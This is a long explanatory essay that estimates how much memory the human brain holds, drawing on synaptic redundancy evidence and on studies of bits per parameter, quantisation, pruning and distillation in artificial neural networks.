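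Rewiring lets a network store more per synapse, but it doesn't save a computer as much memory as it saves the brain. The pruned network's information is in its wiring, so a program has to record which tenth of the possible connections exist. Even an ideal code needs 4.7 bits per remaining synapse for this (the match with the estimate from spine sizes is a coincidence). The program would therefore use 4.7 bits of memory for every 3.2 bits it could recover.

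### From 0.05 to about three bits

The results measure different tasks, so their assumptions matter as much as the numbers.

| Network | Bits per synapse (capacity, read by neurons) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's 1,000-neuron example | 0.05 | Two strengths; recall from part of a memory |
| Barrett and van Rossum | 0.11 | One neuron; tells familiar patterns from new ones |
| Hopfield's 1982 network | 0.14 | Unlimited strengths; learning stops before overload |
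| Hebbian benchmark | 0.64 | Only half the patterns recalled without error |
| Willshaw | Up to 0.69 | Two strengths; huge network; few active neurons; complete cues |
| Gardner's limit | 2 | Any strengths; repeated training; error-free cues |
| Willshaw after pruning | 3.2 | Five active neurons in 100,000; unused synapses removed |

For 10^14 synapses, the range works out to about 0.7 to 40 terabytes. The lower part is more plausible for the brain if most of its wiring stays fixed and it has to recall memories from incomplete cues. Rewiring could raise the figure to several bits per synapse, but only if the brain replays its memories often enough and represents each one with very few neurons.

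The 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated is 5,900 times smaller than 59 terabytes. The lowest figure in the table is about 90 times smaller than 4.7 bits, so interference of this kind would still leave a factor of about 65 unexplained. The networks in the table are also filled close to their limits with unrelated memories. A brain that kept spare capacity, or stored the same information in several places, would hold less than these figures allow.

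## How redundant the brain's storage is

The memory a machine could save by dropping duplicates depends on what fraction of the brain's storage is copies. If half of all synapses only duplicate the other half, deleting the duplicates halves the total. Cutting the total a thousandfold would mean doing without 99.9% of the storage.

Neuroscientists use the word "redundancy" for several different findings, and some of them have little to do with storage.

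### Synapses that often fail

Estimates differ on how often a synapse in the hippocampus transmits the spikes that reach it. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), the press release for the study that found 26 sizes of synapse, puts the success rate at 10 to 20%. *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* gives an average of 20%.

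If a synapse releases its chemical signal with probability p, then n independent synapses all fail to release it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, it takes 21 synapses to give a 99% chance of at least one release. *Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* gives a range of 20 to 70% for p. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* calculates 31% for a cat's visual cortex and 45% for a rat's, based on a model of energy use.

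| Chance of release per spike | Synapses needed for a 99% chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 31% | 13 |
| 45% | 8 |
| 70% | 4 |

The brain can get around failed releases without storing extra copies of a connection, because the failures are noise in reading a synapse and leave its stored strength unchanged. So a computer's more reliable memory doesn't imply that it needs only one connection for every 21 in the brain. If each spike has a 20% chance of causing a release, 21 spikes in a row through one synapse have a 99% chance of causing at least one, the same as a single spike sent through 21 copies. At 25 spikes a second, 21 spikes take less than a second. A neuron that has to respond faster can add up many different inputs. If 1,000 synapses are active at once, about 200 will release, and the number typically varies by only 13 either way.

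Extra release sites don't always make a connection reliable. According to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, recordings from hippocampal and neocortical neurons show that all of a connection's sites fail 30 to 40% of the time, even with as many as ten sites. If ten sites act independently, each must release neurotransmitter only about 10% of the time.

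A synapse's failures to release neurotransmitter may even be useful. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* suggests that they conserve the synapse's resources. They also give receptors on the receiving side time to recover. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* presents a calculation in which, at 20 spikes a second, a synapse that released every time would produce only a third of the current of one that released 20% of the time. A computer has no receptors to rest, so it could leave out the failures, but this would save no storage because they don't take up any.

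### Several synapses between the same two neurons

Brain maps show how often one neuron duplicates its connection to another. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a fragment of human cortex containing about 150 million synapses. When an axon contacted a cell, it made one synapse in 96.5% of cases, two in 3%, three in 0.35% and four or more in 0.09%. That is an average of about 1.04 synapses per connection, so a machine that merged the duplicates would need about 4% fewer synapses.

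This figure is probably too low, because the software often broke one axon into pieces and counted them as separate inputs. The researchers corrected the tracing of one axon by hand. It contacted 397 cells, 72% of them through one synapse, 16% through two, 7% through three and 2% through four. It made 53 synapses on a single inhibitory neuron and averaged at least 1.6 synapses per cell. But they chose this axon because the software had already found at least 19 of its synapses on one cell, so it may be unusual.

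Maps of the mouse's visual cortex give similar averages for excitatory neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, with an average of 1.13 synapses each. Some connections involving inhibitory neurons have many more. *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons* (Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) traced 12 cells and found an average of 1.1 synapses on each excitatory target and 1.9 on each inhibitory one, with a maximum of 28. Some of these counts may be low because two neurons could also connect outside the imaged block.

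Earlier research found far more duplication. Song and Benna (2024), in *Parallel Synapses with Transmission Nonlinearities Enhance Neuronal Classification Capacity*, cite reports of four to six synapses between certain pairs of cells in the whisker area of the rat cortex, and a computer reconstruction with 5 to 25 synapses per pair. Duplication may therefore vary a lot between regions and cell types. But even if every connection in the brain had 25 synapses and a machine needed only one, the 59-terabyte figure would fall only to 2.4 terabytes.

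Very strong connections are rare, but many neurons have at least one. In the human fragment, 39% of the 2,743 neurons with the most complete inputs had at least one input with seven or more synapses. Nobody knows what these strong connections are for, but Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* suggests that they might produce especially fast responses or encode very important memories.

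### What a second synapse adds

Two synapses between the same two neurons may store different information. In the mouse pairs that Dorkenwald and colleagues studied, both synapses were usually in the same size class, large or small. Recording both classes would take 1.96 bits per pair if they were independent. Because they tend to match, an ideal code needs only 1.66 bits, a saving of 16%. If the synapses were exact copies, it would save half.

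Hiratani and Fukai (2018) argue in *Redundancy in synaptic connections enables neurons to learn optimally* that the extra synapses help a neuron learn from few examples. In their model, the synapses that one neuron makes on another act as guesses about how strong the connection should be. The method resembles particle filtering, a statistical technique that keeps several guesses, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence, and occasionally replaces the worst ones.

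Suppose an input has three synapses at different distances from the cell body. Signals weaken on the way there, so the synapses have effects of 1, 2 and 3 units. If learning has given them weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, their combined effect is 2.1 units. When a synapse loses nearly all its weight, the neuron can remove it and grow another elsewhere. The spread of the weights also records how uncertain the estimate is, which a single strength can't do. A learner needs this information to change its estimate quickly when it has little evidence and slowly when it has a lot.

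Hiratani and Fukai start from experiments suggesting that most connections in the cortex have several synapses. In the newer maps, most excitatory connections don't, so the mechanism may apply only to a minority of them. A computer could also do something similar with less storage. In the example, it could store the estimate, 2.1, and its standard deviation, 0.7, instead of three positions and three weights. Reducing the connection to a single number would lose the record of uncertainty.

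Song and Benna found that parallel synapses can also increase the number of patterns a neuron can learn. They gave each synapse its own threshold, slope and maximum response. With two such synapses per input, a model neuron with 100 inputs could learn to classify about 600 random patterns, compared with roughly 200 for a neuron with one ordinary synapse per input. If parallel synapses all respond in proportion to their input, a second one adds nothing that a stronger single synapse couldn't do.

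The gain disappears when measured per unit of storage. Each of these synapses has three adjustable numbers, so the neuron learns about one pattern per number, compared with two for the simpler neuron. The arrangement would help a brain that is short of axons, but it wouldn't save a computer any memory on random patterns. But when Song and Benna trained networks of roughly equal size to recognise images of handwritten digits, those with parallel synapses were 0.75 to 2 percentage points more accurate.

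Extra connections might also make up for a poor learning rule. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary (2019) calculated that adding apparently redundant neurons and synapses makes learning faster and more precise, up to a certain network size. They found that the extra pathways reduce the effect of errors in the learning rule and of uncertainty about how well the task is going. But every synapse also adds random noise, and beyond the best size the noise outweighs the benefit. A computer that calculates its errors exactly would need fewer extra pathways, though it may face the same uncertainty about the task.

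### One edge detector, learned thousands of times

The clearest case of repeated storage is in the visual cortex, where, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, each small patch has to learn to detect edges for itself. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, shows how much storage a computer can save by reusing the same weights across an image. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering a square of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The network applies these filters' 34,848 weights at 3,025 positions in the image. If every position had its own copy, the layer would need 105 million weights, more than the 61 million in the entire network.

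Without any weight sharing, AlexNet would have about 724 million weights, 12 times as many as it does. The saving over the whole network is much smaller than 3,025-fold because, although four more layers share their weights across the image, the last three don't, and they contain 96% of the parameters.

The saving in a brain is limited by how much of it repeats similar processing. The visual cortex is 18% of the neocortex, so leaving out all of it would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.2. Other areas, such as the brain's maps of the skin, also repeat similar processing. If such areas made up half the cortex and a machine could replace them with something of negligible size, the total would fall by a factor of two.

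Experiments on people support the idea that patches of the visual cortex learn separately. In 1991 Avi Karni and Dov Sagi trained volunteers to spot a small group of tilted lines in one part of their visual field. The volunteers got much better, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to other parts of the field. Later experiments found that the improvement can carry over if people also practise a different task at the new position, so the separation isn't complete. Part of the repeated machinery is also present before any learning. Some neurons in young animals respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle before the animals have opened their eyes.

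A computer can drop nearly all of these repeats, apart from the few copies that its processors need while running.

### Neurons with overlapping signals

Many neurons respond to the same things. If the activity of each of two neurons supplies one bit about what an animal sees, the two together may supply only 1.5 bits, because half a bit is redundant.

In 2005 Jason Puchalla and colleagues measured redundancy in salamander retinas by recording from many output cells at once. They found significant overlap in the information carried by cells up to half a millimetre apart. Any two neighbours shared only a moderate amount, but each cell overlapped with many others, and the researchers estimated that the retina represents visual information about ten times over.

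The overlap seems to shrink at later stages of processing, at least for hearing. Gal Chechik and colleagues played natural sounds to cats and recorded from neurons in the midbrain, the thalamus and the auditory cortex, which process sound in that order. The midbrain neurons were considerably more redundant than those in the two later stages. Applying the retina's factor of ten to the cortex would therefore probably overstate the redundancy there.

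Learning can increase redundancy between neurons. In a brain-machine interface, an animal controls a device through electrodes that record some of its neurons. *Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* reports that redundancy rose with practice among the neurons that controlled the device and fell among the others. Neuroscience News' *Why Learning Makes Brain Cells Work Together, Not Apart* describes an experiment in which neurons shared more information as animals learned a task, but only when the animals were actively engaged in it. These increases suggest that some redundancy is useful, because we would expect practice to reduce it if it were just waste left over from evolution.

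One possible benefit of redundancy is faster learning. *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* models a group of neurons that together produce a movement with two components. Two neurons would be enough in principle, so any more are redundant. With more neurons, the model adapts faster when something disturbs its movements.

Having more neurons than signals can also help the brain tell similar things apart. In the cerebellum, for example, a huge layer of granule cells receives signals from far fewer inputs. *Frozen algorithms*, a review of how wiring helps learning, explains that this expansion can separate inputs that tend to occur together, which makes it easier to learn different responses to them. The granule cells carry no more information than their inputs, so they are highly redundant by the measure used for the retina. A machine without them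 would have to separate the inputs in some other way.

All these measurements describe activity, and activity can be redundant when storage isn't. Two neurons might respond to the same picture because they receive the same input, while their synapses store different associations with it. Conversely, two neurons that are never active together could store the same fact. The factor of ten is therefore only a rough guide to how often a brain repeats what it stores.

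### Rats that remember with part of their cortex

The best-known argument for redundant memory comes from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who spent decades looking for the place where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. He trained rats to run mazes, removed different parts of their cortex and tested them again. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that the damage to their performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where. He later reported that rats could still tell visual patterns apart with only about a sixtieth of their visual cortex left.

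Lashley found that rats did steadily worse in the maze as their lesions got larger. If the cortex held ten complete copies of the maze memory in ten places, removing three should have made little difference. The result fits better with a memory spread over the whole cortex, or with a task that uses many abilities. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, so damage to any sensory area removes some of its cues.

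Artificial networks show how memories can survive the loss of synapses that have no backups. Suppose a Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons stores 50 patterns, well below its limit of about 140, and then loses half its synapses at random. The signal that pushes each neuron towards its correct state falls by half, while the noise from other patterns falls by only 29%. The noise therefore rises from 22% of the signal to 32%, which puts only about one neuron in 1,300 into the wrong state. All 50 patterns survive almost intact, but the network's limit falls to about 70. The patterns survive because the network had spare capacity, and a full network would have lost all of them.

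Recovery after damage can also come from relearning. When Lashley removed the visual cortex of rats that had learned to choose the brighter of two lights, they lost the habit completely, then relearned it in about as many trials as before. Someone who tested them only after they had relearned it would have thought the memory had survived.

### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cerebral cortex to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to speak, read and attend school. Michael Granovetter and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 40 people who had this surgery as children averaged more than 80% on tests of recognising words and faces. They scored lower than people with both hemispheres, but their scores depended little on which hemisphere remained, even though recognising words normally depends more on the left hemisphere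 and recognising faces more on the right.

Recovery after hemispherectomy is good evidence that half the cortex can support much of what people do, which would justify dividing the memory estimate by about two, but it doesn't show that the two halves store the same things. Most patients have the operation before they have learned most of what an adult knows, and disease has often damaged the removed half for years, giving the other half time to take over. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually have severe and lasting problems with language, which they wouldn't have if the right hemisphere held a complete copy of what they had learned.

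The operation also causes permanent impairments. Patients lose sight on one side of the visual field, and the hand opposite the removed hemisphere usually remains weak and clumsy. Many have intellectual disabilities, although the effects of surgery are hard to separate from those of the epilepsy. A machine with half the storage might have comparable impairments.

### Hydrocephalus and Parkinson's disease

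Some people have estimated much greater redundancy from cases of hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses it against the skull. In 1980 the journal *Science* reported on a student whom the British paediatrician John Lorber had scanned. The student had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, but Lorber estimated that the student's brain weighed only 50 to 150 grams, compared with the normal 1.5 kilograms or so. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a person can do without 90 to 97% of the brain.

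Lorber's estimate of the brain's weight is doubtful because he inferred it from early scans, which showed thin layers of tissue poorly. Even a thin layer can hold a large share of the brain's volume. If the brain were a ball 14 centimetres across and fluid reduced it to an outer shell one centimetre thick, the shell would still have 37% of the ball's volume. Volume is also a poor measure of how many synapses remain, because slow pressure can squeeze and stretch tissue without killing most of its neurons, and it tends to damage the long fibres beneath the cortex more than the cortex itself.

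A better-documented case had a less impressive outcome. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. He had gone to hospital because of weakness in his leg. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95% of people's. He had had hydrocephalus since infancy, so he had learned nearly everything with an unusual brain. His case therefore doesn't show that an ordinary adult could lose as much tissue and keep their memories.

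Parkinson's disease provides another argument for redundancy, because its symptoms appear late. By the time patients have trouble moving, they have lost between about 30% and 70% of the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits, depending on the study. But the surviving cells compensate by releasing more dopamine, and the cells that receive it can become more sensitive. Careful examination also finds earlier problems, such as a weaker sense of smell. The dopamine cells mainly broadcast a signal that adjusts the activity of other cells, so losing half of them without obvious symptoms doesn't show how many copies of a memory the brain stores.

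### Different parts that do the same job

Biologists use the word "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can do the same job. These parts may store quite different information, even if they look redundant because removing one doesn't change behaviour.

In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to go from one arm of a cross-shaped maze to food in another, then started them from the opposite side. After eight days of training, most rats went to where the food had been, so they had learned its location. After sixteen days, most made the same turn as before and ended up in the wrong arm. When the researchers numbed the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, the rats went to the correct arm again. Their brains had stored both a location and a turn, and either was enough to find food from the usual starting point.

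A machine could keep one of these memories and still pass the original test, but it would fail whenever it needed the other. Compression can't combine them, because you can't work out either one from the other without knowing where the rat started. If we lowered the memory estimate based on damage experiments, we would count such pairs as duplicates and lower it too much.

Targeted damage gives less support to the idea of backup copies. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues altered about 15% of the neurons in one part of the amygdala, a region important for fear, so that these cells were more likely to take part in a memory. They then taught the mice to fear a tone. Killing the altered neurons after training removed the fear, while killing a similar number at random didn't. The mice could learn the fear again afterwards, but they shouldn't have needed to if another part of the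 brain had held a complete copy that worked on its own.

Other memories may have more backups than a simple fear does, but some small brain injuries in people have equally specific effects. A stroke in a particular area can leave a person unable to recognise familiar faces, and they may never regain the ability even though most of their cortex is intact.

### How large a discount the evidence allows

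No study appears to have directly measured how many times a brain stores a memory. To do so, researchers would have to know how many bits an animal had learned, identify the synapses that stored them, and find out how few of those synapses would have been enough. Current experiments can find some of the cells that take part in a memory, but they can't measure how many bits it contains.

The anatomical evidence supports reducing the memory estimate by a factor of up to about two. Merging duplicate synapses reduces the total by a factor of 1.04 to 1.6, and sharing what the visual cortex learns reduces it by at most another factor of 1.2. Multiplying the larger figures gives 1.9, which would bring 59 terabytes down to about 30. The children with one hemisphere suggest a similar factor, but it reflects how little brain tissue a person can learn with rather than how much duplication an ordinary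 brain contains.

A more generous estimate would assume that the whole brain repeats its stored information as often as the salamander's retina repeats its signals. That would raise the redundancy factor to about 20 and leave three terabytes. The factor would have to be 590 to reach even the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes settled on.

Interference between memories could account for the difference. Combining a discount of 20 with the 90-fold loss in the least efficient recall network would leave 33 gigabytes. But this uses the most extreme figure for each effect and probably counts some losses twice, because overlapping activity is part of what lets a network recall a memory from an incomplete cue. Replacing the discount of 20 with the anatomical factor of two leaves about 330 gigabytes. That would fall to Byrnes's original 10 only if most of the remaining capacity were empty, or if most synapses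 did something other than store what a person has learned.

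## What artificial neural networks show about storage and compression

Nobody knows how many bits a brain has learned, which makes its redundancy hard to measure. Redundancy is easier to measure in artificial neural networks because researchers can write the training data themselves and so know how much information it contains. They can also count the parameters, test what the network recalls, and delete part of it to see what goes wrong. These experiments show how much storage a working network needs for a given amount of knowledge, although a parameter isn't a synapse and these networks learn very differently from people.

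### From under one bit per parameter to nearly four

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, so a model could only memorise them. The birth city, for example, was one of 200, which takes 7.6 bits. The attributes other than the name take about 48 bits in all. In a set of a million people, the name adds about 7 more, for a total of about 55 bits per person.

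As in Landauer's experiments, only the fall in uncertainty counts as learning. If training raises the probability a model assigns to the right city from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, the model has learned 6.6 bits.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, whatever their depth or width, and about 1 bit per parameter when trained on each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 1.75 gigabytes, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

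Models store less useful knowledge from ordinary training data, because much of it is worthless. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on meaningless data. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. If a trained model could compress a sequence to 100 bits, it had memorised the other 604. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

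Longer training raises the figure slightly. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence test on a model with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. But training time doesn't explain the whole gap between random sequences and facts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, presented each fact up to 40,000 times. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the contents chosen at random. Their larger tests still gave only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

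| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter (capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, long training | 3.95 |

The amount a model stores per parameter can depend more on the type of material than this table suggests. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorise random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

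Basareh and colleagues also claim that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width. This is true only if we leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word. Their largest test had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had 4,617 parameters outside the table and around 316,000 in it. Even at 32 bits each, the 4,617 parameters could hold no more than 148,000 bits, so most of the facts must have been in the table. The result therefore doesn't show a way around the limit of a few bits per parameter.

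### A trillion parameters against 10^14 synapses

A trillion parameters can hold 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each, about 1/130 of the 59 terabytes that 10^14 synapses could hold at 4.7 bits each. At 2 bits each, the parameters can hold 250 gigabytes, or 1/235 of the synapses' capacity.

This comparison flatters the brain, because 4.7 bits is what someone could read from a synapse with a microscope, while 3.6 bits is what the network itself can recall. Theoretical networks of synapses recall 0.05 to 3.2 bits per synapse, which gives 0.7 to 40 terabytes for the brain. A trillion parameters would hold two-thirds of the lower figure and about a ninetieth of the higher one. (Gardner's limit of two bits per synapse doesn't apply to a language model. It is for a single neuron that answers yes or no, while a language model has many layers and chooses between thousands of tokens.)

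The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the models whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. The largest of those had about 20 million parameters, and a trillion is 50,000 times as many. They trained two larger models, the bigger with 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a formula that uses capacity to predict how well an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training data. The six predictions were off by between 0.4 and 9 percentage points, which supports the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter at that size only indirectly. Nobody seems to have measured the capacity of a trillion-parameter model by training it on random data.

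A real model of that size probably stores less knowledge than it could, because its training text contains plenty of junk and many facts appear in it only a few times.

### Fewer bits for each parameter

Developers usually train networks with 16 bits of memory per parameter, several times the information each parameter holds. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values. Developers can round the parameters after training, or during training so that the network adapts to the rounding.

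Allen-Zhu and Li lost nothing when they rounded finished networks to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, ran the biography test at five levels of precision. These are their results for a model with about 27 million parameters, in bits of knowledge per parameter:

| Memory per parameter | Rounded after training (best method) | Rounded during training | Rounded during training, better schedule |
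|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (no rounding) | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1.58 bits (three values) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The better schedule shortens the last phase of training, in which the network makes smaller and smaller changes.

With 4-bit weights, the best network uses about 3.3 bits of memory for each bit of knowledge it stores, compared with 9.3 with 16-bit weights. Landauer's estimate of what an adult has learned would take 125 megabytes after ideal compression and about 400 megabytes in a network like this. Even a well-compressed network therefore has some redundancy, but its roughly threefold overhead is far below a factor of a thousand.

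The lowest figures may exaggerate the loss. Much of the fall came from one item, the month of birth, which the three-value networks never learned to predict. The parameters for the names of the months kept growing until predictions of the month were badly wrong, while the networks' other predictions stayed the same. A different measure of capacity showed no fall at that point, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the networks really lost.

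Low precision looks better when the designer can spend the saved memory on more parameters. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, trained three language models whose parameters each took up about 7.8 gigabytes:

| Parameters | Bits per parameter (memory) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 33.2% | 27.9% | 12.8% |
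| 12 billion | 4 | 50.9% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| 31 billion | 1 | 51.6% | 45.3% | 18.3% |

Using smaller models, the researchers fitted a formula in which a parameter with b bits is worth 1 − e^(−b/3.32) of a full-precision one. Each block of parameters also shares a scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. With that included, a 4-bit parameter is worth 72% of a full-precision one and a 1-bit parameter 31%, so the three models are worth about 4, 8.7 and 9.7 billion full-precision parameters. The extra parameters slow the model somewhat. On the researchers' graphics card, the 31-billion-parameter model produced 61 tokens a second, and the 4-billion-parameter model produced 89.

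If brains face a similar trade-off, a huge number of imprecise synapses, each holding only one or two bits, could be an efficient use of limited storage.

### Whether facts or reasoning go first

Pruning, which deletes parameters instead of rounding them, seems to impair fact recall before it impairs in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that models began to lose facts from their training after about 30% of their parameters were removed, but could still use information supplied in the prompt after losing 60 to 70%.

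Quantisation, which stores a network's parameters in fewer bits, seems to work only up to a point. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that rounding finished models to 4 bits per parameter does almost no harm, while rounding to 3 bits causes large losses, which are worse on reasoning tasks than on others. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern, with the biggest losses in small models and on long problems.

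The two results may be compatible. If a model gets each step of a solution right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. If rounding lowers its accuracy per step to 99%, its chance of completing all 100 falls to about 37%. A small loss of precision can ruin a long calculation even if the model still has the right method. Many general tests cover well-known facts, so they could fail to detect the loss of obscure ones.

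Models with spare capacity probably also lose less when compressed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave their models more facts than they could hold, and rounding to 4 bits after training destroyed about 90% of what the models had stored. But *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested ordinary models of around 8 billion parameters on factual questions and found that 4 bits was the "sweet-spot" and only the 2-bit versions failed completely.

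Retraining can recover much of the reasoning ability lost in compression. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares retrained 2-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the 16-bit originals on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had its score fall from 41.4% to 12.3%, while the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 73.6% to 57.7%. On an easier mathematics test, the retrained 2-bit version of the smallest model scored 73%, compared with 1% for a published 2-bit version.

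Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also preserves reasoning well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions solved 72.6%, while a model of the same size trained by trial and error solved only 47%. The lower score was evidently due to the training method rather than a lack of capacity.

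Knowledge of obscure facts is harder to compress. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on up to 1,400 questions about facts such as when a little-known institution was founded. Among the 93 models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Going from 671 billion parameters to 32 billion would therefore lower the score on Li's test by about 21 points, compared with 7 on the AIME.

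Li divides what a model learns into procedural abilities, which better methods can compress, and facts, which take up a fixed number of bits. A machine that only has to match a person would therefore need less memory than a large language model, since people know far fewer obscure facts. Most of a large model's parameters might be storing things that no single person knows.

### Starting large and shrinking afterwards

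Large networks often contain much smaller ones that work equally well. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues deleted eight-ninths of AlexNet's 61 million parameters and retrained the rest, and the network recognised images as accurately as before.

A small network made by pruning a large one might not have been able to learn the task by itself. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned some trained image networks to between 10 and 20% of their original size, reset the remaining parameters to their values from before training, and trained them again. The small networks reached the accuracy of the large ones. When the small networks started from new random values instead, they learned more slowly and were less accurate. A large network contains a vast number of possible small ones, so at least one of them is likely to have a good starting point. This is similar to Byrnes's idea that spare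 capacity holds hypotheses that will mostly turn out to be wrong.

Training a small network from scratch sometimes works as well as pruning a large one. Also in 2018, Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that when pruning removed whole units from an image network, the smaller network could usually reach the same accuracy if it was trained from new random values. For language models, pruning an existing model usually takes less training than starting from scratch. In 2024, Nvidia pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and reported that this needed up to 40 times less training text than training models of those sizes from scratch.

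According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study called ParetoQ compared ways to train models with 1 to 4 bits per parameter. Models did better if they spent about 90% of their training at full precision before switching to fewer bits.

Learning something can take much more memory than using it afterwards. How much more depends on the method, and a small network may match a larger one if it trains for long enough on enough data.

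### The same score from fewer parameters

Newer models need fewer parameters than older ones to reach the same score. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. A model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of two. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the trend across 29 open models was that density doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly twelvefold increase per year.

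That rate can't describe human-level ability for long. Li cites a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, the rate Li uses, 70 billion parameters would have shrunk to about 56 million in three years. The tenfold reduction in Li's example means density doubled every 11 months. This is only one example, and a smaller model might also have matched the old one. Developers can also raise scores on well-known tests by training on similar questions, which makes density appear to rise faster than ability.

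Factual knowledge shows little sign of the trend. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, scores on the obscure questions should have risen by about 31 percentage points every two years among models of the same size. They rose by about 3, which could be due to chance. The uncertainty allows for some progress, but factual density doubled no faster than about every 14 months.

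Li's way of choosing questions would exaggerate the link between a model's size and how many facts it can recall. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of them because a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. But the link also holds across models from 19 developers, most of which had no part in choosing the questions, so the filtering is unlikely to explain all of it.

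### Upper bounds from open models

If a model does a task at human level, its size is an upper bound on the memory the task requires. This works only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A 2-bit version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model takes up about 4 gigabytes and solves 57.7% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics contest. A typical entrant, who has already done well in an earlier contest, solves roughly five or six of the fifteen problems. Some of the problems may have been in the model's training data, but it seems safe to say that this kind of mathematics doesn't need terabytes of memory.

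The upper bound on the memory needed for harder mathematics is higher so far. In November 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters and takes up about 685 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. DeepSeek reported that it reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90. To get these results it wrote and checked many attempts at each proof, which took much more computation than its size suggests.

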